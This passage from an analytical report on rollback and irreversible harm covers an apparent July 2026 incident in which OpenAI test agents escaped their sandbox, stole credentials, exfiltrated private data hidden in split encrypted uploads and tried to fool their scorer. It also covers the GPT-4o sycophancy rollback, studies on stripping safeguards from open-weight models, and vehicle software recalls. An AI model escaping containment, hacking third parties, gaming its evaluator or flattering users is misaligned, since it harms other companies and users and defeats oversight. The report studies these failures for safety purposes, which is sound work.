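| Thieves copy a hosted model's parameters | Perhaps never | Hours | No | It can't reach the stolen copy |

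The team can leave the refund policy to a later patch. A "no" in either of the last two columns is a reason to test for the failure before release, or to prevent it by design. Better monitoring helps with failures that people can undo but rarely notice, while very fast failures need an automatic stop because people can't meet and decide in time.

Whether someone can undo a harm often depends on details, such as what kind of information leaked. Changing a password makes the leaked one worthless, but a patient can't change a leaked medical history.

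### The value of waiting to learn

Two papers from 1974 explain how irreversibility should affect a decision. Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher's *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* considers whether to develop a natural area whose future worth is uncertain. Claude Henry independently reached a similar result in *Investment Decisions Under Uncertainty*.

Suppose a dam would permanently flood a valley. An ordinary cost-benefit analysis compares the average gain from building it with the average loss. But people may know more next year about what the valley is worth, and if they wait, they can still choose whether to flood it. Economists call the value of keeping that choice open its option value. Arrow and Fisher showed that losing this value counts against building now, even for someone who cares only about average outcomes. Henry showed that replacing uncertain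 quantities with their averages biases the decision towards the irreversible option.

Waiting has option value only if it brings information that could change the decision. A developer gets no such value from delaying a launch by three months if it runs no new tests, or if it would launch regardless of the results.

### A worked example

In this invented example, releasing a model now is worth $30 million to society, before counting any harm. Delaying the release for testing costs $10 million of that. There is a 5 per cent chance the model has a serious flaw. The tests catch 80 per cent of such flaws, and the developer withholds the model if they find one.

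Testing first therefore leads to a release 96 per cent of the time, including a 1 per cent chance of releasing a flawed model. The table gives the average value of each choice in millions of dollars.

| | Permanent harm of $1 billion | Correction limits harm to $100 million |
|---|---|---|
| Release now | 30 − 0.05 × 1,000 = −20 | 30 − 0.05 × 100 = 25 |
| Test first | 0.96 × 20 − 0.01 × 1,000 = 9.2 | 0.96 × 20 − 0.01 × 100 = 18.2 |
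| Never release | 0 | 0 |

If the harm is permanent, a developer who compared only releasing now with never releasing would reject the model. Testing first makes the model worth $9.2 million, because the developer can still withhold it if the results are bad. If a correction would limit the harm, the delay costs more than the tests save, so releasing now is better.

The two choices are equally good when a flaw would do $270 million of harm. A developer that isn't sure its correction would work can compare the expected harm with that figure. When a successful correction would limit the harm to $100 million and a failed one would leave it at $1 billion, releasing now is better only if the correction has more than about an 81 per cent chance of working.

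A soft budget constraint can hide this difference. Suppose a flaw would do $1 billion of permanent harm, but the developer would pay for only a fifth of it. Releasing now is worth $20 million to the developer, while testing first is worth $17.2 million. The developer therefore releases now, even though this causes an average net loss of $20 million when everyone's gains and losses are counted.

The case for testing also depends on how good the tests are. With permanent harm of $1 billion, tests that caught fewer than about 61 per cent of flaws would leave so much risk that it would be better never to release the model. Delay can also do permanent harm, for instance if patients die before a useful medical system is approved. Any decision to delay has to take those deaths into account, and in some cases they could outweigh the danger that the tests would remove.

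### The break-in at Hugging Face

The example assumes that testing harms nobody, but in July 2026 OpenAI's tests harmed another company. OpenAI was using a set of tasks named ExploitGym to measure how well its models could attack software. Some of the models got out of their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI described the events in a technical report that August.

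A research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release carried out most of the attack. GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already on sale, also took part. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards on both models to measure their full abilities.

The test environment was supposed to keep agents off the open internet, but they got out through Artifactory, an internal OpenAI package store from which they could install software. OpenAI's account shows several earlier chances to stop them.

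| 2026 | What the agents did | How OpenAI responded |
|---|---|---|
| 26 May | Reached the internet through a flaw in Artifactory during training | An internal team noticed some unauthorised internet access around this time |
| 27 June | Scanned the internal network, which set off an alert | Staff traced the activity to ExploitGym but advised that the test need not stop |
| 4–7 July | Overloaded Artifactory, after gaining administrator access to it in June | Took it offline, blocked the known weaknesses and resumed cyber tests on 7 July |
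| 8–10 July | Found another way to the internet and collected exposed login credentials of Hugging Face users | Did not detect it |
| 11–13 July | Broke into Hugging Face | Did not detect it |
| 19–20 July | Attacked OpenAI's own systems, which set off another alert | Stopped the test, found the link to Hugging Face and told the company |

The repair in early July was a small case of releasing first and fixing later. OpenAI fixed the weaknesses it knew about and restarted its tests, but a day later agents got out through the same program, Artifactory. Some of them had trained while agents could use it to reach the internet and leave each other messages. The patch blocked the old route, but the model may already have learned to look for a way out.

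The agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production workers, the processes that handle users' datasets. In under 13 hours they went from controlling one worker to having administrator access across several groups of machines. They also downloaded four private code repositories.

METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, investigated the attack with a researcher from Redwood Research. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Many had been given tasks that were impossible by mistake, so they looked for ways to fool the program that scored them. Within hours they had worked out how to produce the passing answers, but they believed the scorer would also check how they had obtained them. As far as METR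 knows, OpenAI had never built that check.

In its first public account, OpenAI (2026) said the models had broken in to get the test solutions. METR thinks they did so mainly to learn how the scorer worked. METR's three investigators spent only six days at OpenAI and relied heavily on AI tools to read more than a thousand long transcripts. They describe these tools as often unreliable, and they did not check OpenAI's technical report.

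Hugging Face itself detected the intrusion and repaired what it could before it knew who was responsible. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the company closed the security holes, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced the stolen credentials. The company found no sign of tampering with its public models or software packages. But the agents had copied private data out of its systems. In one case they encrypted a private archive, split it into five parts and uploaded the parts to a public dataset. Deleting such files can't ensure that nobody else has a copy.

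No rollback could have prevented this harm, because the attack ended a week before OpenAI knew about it. OpenAI later shut down the prototype, locked away its parameters and paused some training, but these steps could only prevent further attacks.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concluded that OpenAI missed several warnings and failed to act on them. OpenAI concedes that, in hindsight, some early signals could have led to a faster response. It also says the monitoring it uses for released products would have recognised the agents' behaviour as unsafe. This is a reason to run such monitoring during tests, even if the test requires switching off the safeguards that make a model refuse.

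Checking for irreversible harms only when approving a release would have been too late here. A company needs to check when it first gives a model tools that might reach other people's systems. In the worked example, if testing itself had a 1 per cent chance of causing $500 million of permanent harm, testing first would be worth $4.2 million instead of $9.2 million. At 2 per cent, testing first would lose money on average, so better isolation can be worth a good deal.

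### Strong models that nobody can recall

OpenAI could lock away its prototype because it controlled all the copies, which the developer of an open-weight model does not. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) compares OpenAI's rollback of GPT-4o with its release of the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b. OpenAI could not reverse that release, and the model had over 3 million downloads a month from Hugging Face.

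Several companies published strong models in this way in late 2026. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) announced a model with 816 billion parameters on 15 October. PYMNTS's *Open Models Crowd the Top as Kimi and Mistral Match the Frontier* reported that the Chinese company Moonshot had published Kimi K3.1 Pro and the French company Mistral had published Large 4. Amazon followed on 1 December with Ergo, which has 1.1 trillion parameters. Business Standard's *Amazon Ergo enters open-weight AI race with 1.1-trillion-parameter model* reported that Ergo's licence lets users modify the model and pass it on. The licence also requires users to follow an acceptable use policy, but Amazon can't see what they do on their own machines.

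How open-weight models compare with the best closed ones depends on the task. Amazon (2026) compared them, largely using its own tests. On Amazon's internal software engineering test, Ergo scored 65.4, ahead of the older closed model GPT-5.5 at 55.3 but well behind Claude Opus 5.5 at 85.3. On DeepSWE, a public coding test, Kimi K3.1 Pro scored higher than every closed model in the comparison. On a public science test, the best open-weight model scored 35.7, while the newest closed models scored between 61 and 70.

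*The State of Open Source AI* (2026), a report by Mozilla, which favours open AI, estimates that open models trail closed ones by about four months on average. If that continues, a dangerous ability that a developer now controls with filters on its own servers could soon appear in models that nobody can withdraw.

Some developers publish one model and keep a stronger one closed. TechCentral.ie's *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open* reported that, according to Meta's Alexandr Wang, the company generally does not open its most advanced technology, for security and performance reasons. Governments could also restrict publication. Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) reported in July that the Trump administration was considering a ban on open-source models. By September, according to Mozilla, Washington had debated a ban and decided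 against it.

### How well safeguards survive tampering

Anyone who has a model's parameters can retrain it, so testing only the published version misses part of the danger. Casper and colleagues knew of only one leading open-weight model, gpt-oss, whose developer had reported trying to retrain it for harmful purposes before release. They appear to have counted in 2025, and no similar survey seems to cover the models published in late 2026. Someone judging one of those releases should ask the developer for the results of such a test.

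Training meant to make safeguards resist tampering has not held up well. In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tried nine kinds of tampering on 21 open-weight models, five of which had extra defences. They scored the models' answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1, giving fuller and more convincing answers higher scores. Every model scored above 0.74 after at least one kind of tampering that reduced its score on a test of general ability by no more than a tenth. These models had at most 8 billion parameters, far fewer than Ergo or Kimi. The score doesn't measure whether a harmful answer would work in practice.

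Casper and colleagues similarly found that researchers often report that their defences withstand training on thousands of harmful examples, but that outside testers have usually defeated even the best defences within several hundred training steps.

Leaving dangerous material out of the training data seems more promising. Casper and colleagues cite studies in which this greatly reduced models' knowledge of biological threats, and the reduction held up better against later retraining. But a similar filter had little effect on gpt-oss, and a model trained without material on a subject can still answer questions about it if a user supplies a textbook or scientific paper.

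### Arguments for and against publishing

Open-weight models also make some corrections easier. A hospital that finds a fault in its own copy can retrain it without waiting for the developer, and can keep using the model if the developer goes out of business. Customers of Claude Fable 5 had no copy to keep using when Anthropic withdrew it in June 2026. Outside researchers can study an open model closely and publish repairs for everyone.

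These repairs help only people who install them. That is enough when users want the fault fixed, as with poor translation from a particular language. It doesn't stop people from using a model to write malicious software, because they will keep the old version. Casper and colleagues report that modified open image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic images of child sexual abuse.

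Defenders may need open models too. After the July break-in, Hugging Face tried to analyse the attack with commercial hosted models, but the models' safeguards blocked its requests because they contained real attack commands. It used the open-weight model GLM-5.2 instead and worked through more than 17,000 recorded events in hours rather than the usual days. This also kept the stolen credentials in those records on its own machines. Hugging Face said it was not arguing against safeguards on hosted models. A hosted service could meet part of this need by giving approved defenders wider access, as OpenAI did for Hugging Face afterwards.

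Another argument for publishing is that a new open model adds little danger if a similar one is already available. This is reasonable for a model that is no more capable than existing ones. The argument doesn't apply to the first developer to publish a model with a dangerous ability, and it can mislead if several companies each publish a slightly more capable model and compare it only with the previous one.

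A developer can also host a model for a while before publishing its parameters. Fast Company Middle East reported that Moonshot released Kimi K3 as a product before it published the parameters. Casper and colleagues recommend this kind of staged release because the developer can watch for unexpected uses while it can still change its plans.

In the worked example, suppose the developer hosts the model instead of testing it in private, at the same cost of $10 million. A flaw that appears during hosting causes $100 million of harm before the developer withdraws the model, while one that appears only after publication causes $1 billion. This plan is worth $11.8 million if hosting reveals 95 per cent of flaws, but only $5.2 million if it reveals 80 per cent. Private testing is worth $9.2 million, so hosting is better only if it reveals more than about 89 per cent of flaws.

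Hosting a model before publishing its parameters may not reveal that many harms, since users of a hosted model can't remove its safeguards as they could after publication. The developer would have to try removing them itself before publication.

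## Reviewing a failed release: the April 2025 GPT-4o update

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within days because the model flattered users and agreed with them too readily, which researchers call sycophancy. OpenAI published two accounts of what went wrong, and reporters later interviewed more than 40 current and former employees. Few AI launch decisions have left as much evidence about whether being able to roll back a release made the developer less careful.

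### How user ratings tipped the balance

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company updates the model. Teams test many small training changes separately, then combine the promising ones. During training, the company scores the model's answers using several reward signals, such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answers.

The April update added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. It also included fresher data and changes to the use of memory. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that the ratings probably made the sycophancy worse because users sometimes prefer agreeable answers.

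An invented example shows how harmless changes can add up to a harmful one. Suppose the main signal gives an honest answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6, while user ratings give them 0.5 and 0.9. If ratings have a weight of w in the total score, the flattering answer wins when

0.6(1 − w) + 0.9w > 0.8(1 − w) + 0.5w,

which means w is above one third. Now suppose ratings start with a weight of 20 per cent and two separate changes each add 10 percentage points. Either change alone leaves the honest answer ahead, but both together put the flattering one ahead. A team that tested only the separate changes would find nothing wrong.

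The updated model endorsed people's doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published on 29 April, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback. The model's written instructions may have contributed too. Fortune (2025) reported that a hacker known as Pliny the Liberator claimed to have extracted the instructions before and after the rollback and found changes that could explain the flattery.

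### The testers' doubts and the decision to launch

OpenAI checked the update in four ways. Offline evaluations, which run a model on fixed sets of questions, generally looked good. Safety evaluations could block a launch, but they dealt mostly with malicious users. In an A/B test, which gives some users the new version and compares their reactions with those of other users, people seemed to like the update. Experts inside the company also talked to the model, and some said it felt slightly off.

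None of these checks measured sycophancy, although staff had discussed the risk for some time and OpenAI had instructed its models to avoid it in the Model Spec, its published description of how they should behave. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at the company, told Fortune it was concerning that OpenAI had deployed a model whose goals so clearly differed from the ones the company wanted.

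Accounts differ on how clearly the testers identified the problem. OpenAI says that nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy during hands-on testing and that some testers were more concerned about tone and style. But three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025), for the New York Times investigation *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had set up a Slack channel to discuss the update's sycophancy. Both accounts could be true if the discussion never reached the formal test results. But if the employees are right, people at OpenAI had identified the fault before the launch, and the missing test explains less of why the update was released.

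OpenAI says it had to decide whether testers' subjective impressions were enough reason to hold back an update with good results. It released the update and later said this was the wrong decision. The A/B test had strongly influenced the choice. Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that users of the winning version, known internally as HH, were more likely to come back each day.

### A quick rollback to another flawed version

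The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. By Sunday OpenAI could see that the model was not behaving as intended, and late that night it changed the instructions placed ahead of each conversation, which it says removed much of the harm. A full rollback began on Monday 28 April and took about 24 hours. Detecting the problem took most of the time between release and correction, and OpenAI then limited the damage before working out the cause.

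The version OpenAI restored had a similar fault. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, it was a March update called GG, and chief executive Sam Altman had complained that the last couple of updates were too sycophantic. OpenAI kept GG because going back further would have lost gains in mathematics, science and coding. Its 29 April post nevertheless told users that they now had a version with more balanced behaviour.

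Altman and other leaders had an earlier warning in March, when they received puzzling emails from people who felt that ChatGPT understood them as nobody else had. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people having mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, including nine who went to hospital and three who died. These cases don't establish how much of the harm came from sycophancy, and HH was live for less than a week, but they suggest that the rollback didn't end the problem.

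### Whether expected rollback weakened care

If OpenAI took less care because it expected to be able to roll back, that should have left some traces.

| Expected trace | Evidence from this launch |
|---|---|
| Someone cited the option of rollback when overruling the testers | Neither OpenAI nor the employees in the Times investigation mention this |
| OpenAI tested updates less as rollback became easier | It has published no figures on its test spending over time |
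| OpenAI tested most where it could not reverse a release | It did extra safety work on its most advanced models, but it could roll back many of those too |
| The people who approved the launch left the repair to others | ChatGPT's own teams met in a "war room" to find the cause, but users bore the harm in the meantime |

OpenAI also tried to retrain its open-weight model gpt-oss for harmful purposes before release. It may have done so because it could not roll back the model once it was released, but the risk of tampering would explain the test equally well.

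The April launch has other possible explanations. OpenAI says its launch process had no test for sycophancy. Such a test was feasible, since its competitor Anthropic had developed one in 2022. But the missing test may itself be a sign of too little care, since OpenAI may have put off building one partly because it expected to be able to roll back a bad update. It may also have thought that tests for malicious use were more urgent.

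Misleading measures are a stronger rival explanation. If managers believed the A/B results, they would have had good reason to launch even without being able to roll the update back. OpenAI also expected the update to be fairly subtle, which would justify a lighter review whether or not the release could be reversed. Daily return visits had become an important measure of success by that April, so the desire for growth could have led to the same decision.

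One case can't settle which of these caused the launch. Suppose someone starts out thinking there is a 50 per cent chance that OpenAI takes less care because it expects to be able to roll releases back. If a launch like this one is 60 per cent likely when that is true and 50 per cent likely when it isn't, the case raises the probability only to about 55 per cent. Minutes of the meeting could be much stronger evidence. If they included a remark that the company could always roll back, and such a remark were ten times as likely if the theory is true, the probability would rise from 50 to 91 per cent. A company that wants to learn from its launches should therefore record why it overruled a tester and what it would have done if the release had been permanent.

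OpenAI's later comments show that it relies on correcting problems after release. It wrote that real-world use helps it spot subtle problems, that its evaluations will sometimes lag behind, and that it will keep moving quickly to fix issues. This could be sensible planned iteration, as long as OpenAI accounts for the harm to users while it learns.

### Why users' approval was a poor test

Research published since then supports the explanation based on misleading measures. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, tested 11 models on 3,027 requests for advice, 2,000 posts about personal conflicts and 6,560 statements describing potentially harmful actions. They counted how often a model explicitly endorsed what the user had done or planned to do. The conflict posts came from a Reddit forum where other members had judged the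 writer to be in the wrong, but the models sided with the writer 51 per cent of the time. The models also endorsed 47 per cent of the potentially harmful actions.

The study's main finding is that models endorsed users' actions 49 per cent more often than humans did. This figure appears to be in percentage points, because it matches the average of the results for the three sets (48, 51 and 47). On that reading, the models endorsed about 87 per cent of actions in the advice requests, compared with 39 per cent for humans.

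Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two of them, participants imagined being in a conflict and read a reply that either endorsed or criticised their behaviour. In the third, 800 participants discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a model over eight turns.

| Effect of a sycophantic reply | Imagined conflicts | Real conflicts |
|---|---|---|
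| Belief in being right | 43 to 62 per cent higher | 25 per cent higher |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | 21 to 28 per cent lower | 10 per cent lower |

Participants nevertheless rated the sycophantic replies as 9 to 15 per cent better and were more inclined to use the same source again. An A/B test that counts ratings and return visits would therefore tend to favour a flattering model. Testing the April update on more users in the same way before launch would only have made OpenAI more confident in the wrong answer. The fault became obvious when users could complain publicly in their own words.

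The experiments had no neutral reply, so part of the effect may come from criticism making people more willing to apologise. They also measured people's intentions after a single exchange and didn't track what those people did later.

Frequent use is no better a sign that a model is good for people. OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology surveyed more than 4,000 ChatGPT users and ran a month-long study of 981 people. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the heaviest users had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. This may be because lonely or distressed people use chatbots more, but a company that measures success by whether users return each day will count them among its best results.

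### What OpenAI promised and what it did

OpenAI listed its planned changes in both posts. There is good public evidence that it carried out some of them, but much less evidence that it carried out the ones that would limit its freedom to launch.

| Promise | Evidence that OpenAI carried it out |
|---|---|
| Add tests for sycophancy to the launch process | Strong: it published results for GPT-5 in August 2025 |
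| Improve offline evaluations and A/B tests | Good: it measured sycophancy directly in early A/B tests of GPT-5, and later added tests for emotional reliance |
| Let behaviour problems block a launch, even if A/B results look good | Unconfirmed: publishing a score doesn't show that a bad one would stop a launch |
| Give more weight to expert testers | Unconfirmed: this would show up mainly in internal decisions |
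| Add an opt-in "alpha" phase before some launches | Unconfirmed |
| Tell users about updates in advance, with known limitations | Mixed: users complained of no warning when GPT-4o disappeared in August 2025, but had two weeks' notice in 2026 |
| Give users more control over the model's personality | Strong: they can now choose a style and adjust its warmth |
| Give more weight to long-term satisfaction | Unconfirmed: a staff memo in October 2025 aimed to raise daily users by 5 per cent by the end of the year |

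The memo came with a "Code Orange" message from Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT. He told staff that the company faced its greatest competitive pressure yet and that the new, safer version of the chatbot wasn't connecting with users. Four employees described the message to Hill and Valentino-DeVries. A growth target would give managers the same reason to overrule a tester that they had in April, though it doesn't prove that OpenAI lowered its standards again.

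OpenAI's published scores have improved. In its GPT-5 system card, OpenAI gave the main model a sycophancy score of 0.052, against 0.145 for the most recent GPT-4o (lower is better). In early tests on real traffic, sycophantic answers were 69 per cent less common for free users and 75 per cent less common for paying users. In an October 2025 addendum, OpenAI reported that, after working with more than 170 mental health experts, it had reduced answers that fell short of its standards in sensitive conversations by 65 to 80 per cent.

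Outside researchers have found progress too. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI pourrait enfin corriger le plus gros problème de ChatGPT* reported in October 2026 that researchers at the City University of New York and King's College London had found changes in safety between GPT-4o and GPT-5.2. The non-profit laboratory Transluce observed that GPT-5.6 Sol encouraged delusions or dependence less. In OpenAI's own simulations of long conversations about self-harm, newer models followed its safety rules 99 per cent of the time, up from 86 per cent.

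These tests measure different things, so they can't be combined into a ranking of current models. Cheng and colleagues tested an older generation of models, and the newest one from OpenAI was GPT-5, according to The Decoder's *AI sycophancy makes people less likely to apologize*. Informal tests add little. In TechRadar's *‘ChatGPT will glaze anyone regardless’*, a journalist found that ChatGPT agreed more readily that social media makes people lonelier than that it makes them happier. That might be flattery, or ChatGPT might have rated one claim as more plausible.

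### When users want the old model back

OpenAI had more trouble removing GPT-4o itself than the April update. In early August 2025, it made GPT-5 the default and took GPT-4o away from most users. Thousands protested within hours, many under the hashtag #Keep4o, and within days OpenAI brought the model back for paying subscribers.

In *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, Lai (2026) analysed 1,482 posts from the first nine days. About 27 per cent expressed an attachment to GPT-4o as a companion, and 13 per cent described relying on it for work. One user had treated the model as a partner in a creative business and called its sudden loss a huge blow. Many others objected mainly to having no choice, and Lai suggests that this turned private complaints into a collective protest. The posts came from only 381 accounts, all in English on X, so they can't show how most users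 felt.

*The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026) sorted a much larger set of roughly 57,000 posts. Nearly 10 per cent concerned users' rights and AI governance, including how far a company may change a model that people depend on. The attachment extended beyond English speakers. A Japanese user quoted in *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025) had cried all morning and compared the old model to a close friend.

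Users' attachment to a model makes a threat to withdraw it less credible, which is a particular problem when the model's fault is part of what they like. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) cites one researcher's warning that training a model to be emotionally attuned can lead its users to oppose its removal. Some users campaigned for the return of GPT-4o, even though OpenAI had already had to correct it for flattery.

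How long people had used each version probably made a difference. OpenAI removed the April update after only a few days, and its most vocal users were glad. By August, people had had 15 months to build habits and relationships around GPT-4o.

OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, though developers could still use it through the company's API. In *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* (2026), OpenAI said it had earlier restored the model because some subscribers needed more time to move their work and preferred its warmth. By the time it retired the model, OpenAI had added personality controls to newer ones, and only 0.1 per cent of users still chose GPT-4o each day, though that could be hundreds of thousands of people.

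The six months in which GPT-4o and GPT-5 were both available made the change easier for users, but also kept a less safe model in use. In October 2025 Common Sense Media and psychiatrists at Stanford University found GPT-5 better than GPT-4o at detecting mental health problems. By October 2026 OpenAI faced at least 13 lawsuits over harm linked to GPT-4o. A long overlap is suitable when the old model is merely out of date, but if a model is dangerous, the developer needs a substitute that users will accept before it has to withdraw the original.

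## Validating before release when updates are cheap: the record of cars

Carmakers were repairing cars remotely long before OpenAI had a chatbot. They do this with over-the-air updates, which are software changes sent to the car without a workshop visit. Envorso's *Over-the-Air (OTA) Update Status* (2026) dates the first widely recognised over-the-air recall to 2014, when Tesla corrected voltage fluctuations that could start a fire. American regulators publish their files on vehicle defects, so outsiders can often check what happened after a company said it had fixed one.

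### How an American recall works

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) regulates vehicle safety in the United States. A recall usually begins when a manufacturer decides that its vehicles have a safety defect or break a federal standard. NHTSA can also order a recall, but rarely has to. The manufacturer must notify NHTSA within five working days. It must also tell owners, repair the vehicles free of charge and report each quarter how many it has repaired.

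If NHTSA suspects a defect, it opens a preliminary evaluation, which it may upgrade to a more thorough engineering analysis. After a recall, it can open a recall query to find out whether the remedy worked.

A remote software fix is still legally a recall if it removes an unreasonable risk to safety. An NHTSA spokesperson quoted by Teslarati explained that owners need to know about the fix in case the download fails or the remedy proves inadequate. InsideEVs' *Elon Musk Says NHTSA Needs To Stop Calling OTA Updates Recalls* quotes Tesla's chief executive calling the word "outdated & inaccurate" for a tiny update. But as Stanford CIS (2024) pointed out, a defect is no less serious because it is easy to fix. NHTSA made a small concession in December 2024, when it first formally distinguished remote recalls from workshop ones, according to Dealership Guy (2024).

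The dispute over the name has some bearing on incentives. A remote repair costs a manufacturer little, so bad publicity may be one of the larger harms it still suffers from a recall. If companies could make the same repair without a public filing, they would have less reason to prevent the defect.

### What remote repair changes

Manufacturers recalled more than 29 million vehicles in 2024, according to the law firm Sidley. It says workshop recalls are costly and normally leave a large share of defects unrepaired. Completion rates for traditional recalls can be well below 80 per cent, according to BASENOR's *98% of Tesla's 2025 Recalls Fixed OTA*, but this figure is only a rough guide because BASENOR sells Tesla accessories.

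Tesla's December 2023 recall of its Autopilot software did much better, though it took a while. The table uses the counts in NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026).

| Report for the quarter ending | Cars repaired | Share of the 2,031,220 recalled | Cars still unrepaired |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2024 | 1,821,966 | 89.7% | 209,254 |
| June 2024 | 1,917,593 | 94.4% | 113,627 |
| September 2024 | 1,982,431 | 97.6% | 48,789 |
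| December 2025 | 2,007,492 | 98.8% | 23,728 |

A workshop recall that fixed only 80 per cent of these cars would have left about 406,000 unrepaired. Remote repair can also be much faster. In April 2026 Tesla found a fault in its rear-view cameras and began sending out a fix the next day. By the time NHTSA posted the recall notice on 6 May, more than 99.9 per cent of the affected cars had the fix, according to BASENOR's *Tesla 'Recall' for Rearview Camera Delay Is Just a Software Fix*.

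Remote repair could save a carmaker a lot of money. If a workshop visit cost the manufacturer $100 per car (an invented figure), repairing all two million cars would cost about $200 million. For a remote fix, the manufacturer pays mainly for the engineers' time, however many cars receive it. Remote updating therefore gives carmakers the same reason to sell early and repair later that software firms have in the model by Arora and colleagues.

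### Tesla's Autopilot recall

Tesla's Autopilot steers within a lane and adjusts the car's speed to the traffic, but the driver has to supervise it constantly. NHTSA's *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024) summarises an investigation that reviewed 956 crashes reported up to August 2023. Officials set aside 489, for example because data was missing or another driver was at fault. In 211 of the remaining 467, the Tesla hit something ahead that an attentive driver would have had time to avoid or hit less hard. In 145, it left a slippery road, and in 111 it left the road after the driver accidentally switched off the automatic steering. Thirteen of the 467 crashes killed a total of 14 people.

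NHTSA concluded that Autopilot was easy to switch on and did so much of the driving that people trusted it too much, while it only weakly checked that they were paying attention. This resembles risk compensation, since drivers relax because the car seems to be in control. NHTSA called the misuse foreseeable and based its conclusion partly on comparing Autopilot with other companies' systems. Tesla could have made much the same comparison before selling the cars.

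NHTSA opened its preliminary evaluation in 2021 and upgraded it in June 2022. It began presenting its concerns to Tesla in October 2023, and Tesla filed the recall that December. Remote updates sped up only the last stage of the correction, delivering the remedy, which Tesla issued more than two years after the investigation began.

Tesla's remedy made some warnings larger, monitored drivers more closely just after they switched Autopilot on, and required more attention near traffic lights and stop signs away from highways. Drivers who repeatedly ignored warnings lost Autopilot for a week. Tesla also added an optional setting in which overriding the steering also switched off the speed control, so that the car slowed noticeably.

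NHTSA opened a recall query on 25 April 2024, the day it closed the investigation. NHTSA's *Information Request ID RQ24009* (2024), a letter to Tesla, lists 20 crashes of cars that already had the remedy. In nine, the car hit something ahead; in six, it lost grip; and five involved an accidental override. The query's opening summary lists none of the 20 as an injury crash.

With the driver-facing camera covered, NHTSA's laboratory found no difference in when the warnings started before and after the update. The new steering setting was off by default on cars already sold, and drivers could change it while driving. NHTSA also asked why Tesla had since changed the sensitivity of the closer monitoring. Because a company can change a remedy remotely after installing it, a regulator has to keep checking which version it is judging.

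Philip Koopman, who studies automated driving at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2024) that Tesla had tried to do as little as possible. That would make sense if Tesla expected a cheap patch to satisfy its regulator. But the crash counts can't show whether the recall worked, because the 467 crashes occurred over years and the 20 over a few months. NHTSA asked for the weekly mileage of cars with and without the remedy, which would allow a fair comparison. It does not appear to have published a conclusion.

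### Waymo and the school buses

Waymo, a subsidiary of Google's parent company Alphabet, runs driverless taxis. It owns its cars, so it can update all of them without waiting for individual owners to accept the download.

In August 2025 Waymo finished a software release that changed how its cars predict what other road users will do. The cars already had a rule against holding up buses and other priority vehicles. With the new predictions, a car that had stopped for a school bus sometimes concluded that it was in the way and drove on while the bus still had its lights flashing or its stop arm out. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which contains Waymo's account, gives the dates:

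| 2025 | What happened |
|---|---|
| Mid-September | Waymo deployed the release widely |
| 22 September | A car passed a school bus, in the first event Waymo later linked to the fault |
| October | Engineers noticed more such events, found the cause and wrote a correction |
| 30 October | A safety committee decided to send it out ahead of the normal schedule |
| 5–17 November | All 3,067 affected cars received it |
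| 2 December | Waymo's Safety Board decided to file a recall |

The correction reached the last car 56 days after the first known event, and 38 of those days had passed before the committee decided to act. Waymo knew of 12 police citations linked to the fault and no collisions.

The rule about priority vehicles had been harmless until engineers updated a different part of the software. Similarly, OpenAI's changes to GPT-4o had each looked beneficial until the company combined them. Frequent updates make repair easier, but each one can introduce a fault, which a company may miss if it tests only the part it changed.

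School officials documented 19 school bus violations by Waymo vehicles in Austin, Texas, and six in Atlanta. Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* reported that a student was crossing the road in one Austin case. The Austin district wanted Waymo to stop driving near schools at pick-up and drop-off times until it had solved the problem, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). Fines gave Waymo little reason to hurry. EcoloAuto's *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions liées* put the Austin fines at $300 each, and all 12 citations would come to $3,600 at that rate.

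In November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query into 2,895 Waymo vehicles because most of the incidents it had identified happened after the correction. Waymo replied that it had greatly improved its cars' behaviour around school buses and had received no citations since March.

The fix may have lowered the rate of incidents even though most of them came after it. Suppose there were 30 incidents, 12 in the eight weeks before Waymo completed the update and 18 in the 50 weeks after. The weekly rate would have fallen about three-quarters, from 1.5 to 0.36, though school holidays would account for some of that. The real rates are unknown because the total number of incidents is not public, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026).

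Some of the later incidents may also have had other causes. In January 2026 a Waymo car stopped behind a school bus and then drove on after a remote worker wrongly confirmed that no children were present, according to HeadTopics' *NHTSA Questions Waymo School Bus Fix as New Crash Involving Child Raises*. An update that corrected only the car's own decisions would not have prevented this incident.

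### The cases of 2026

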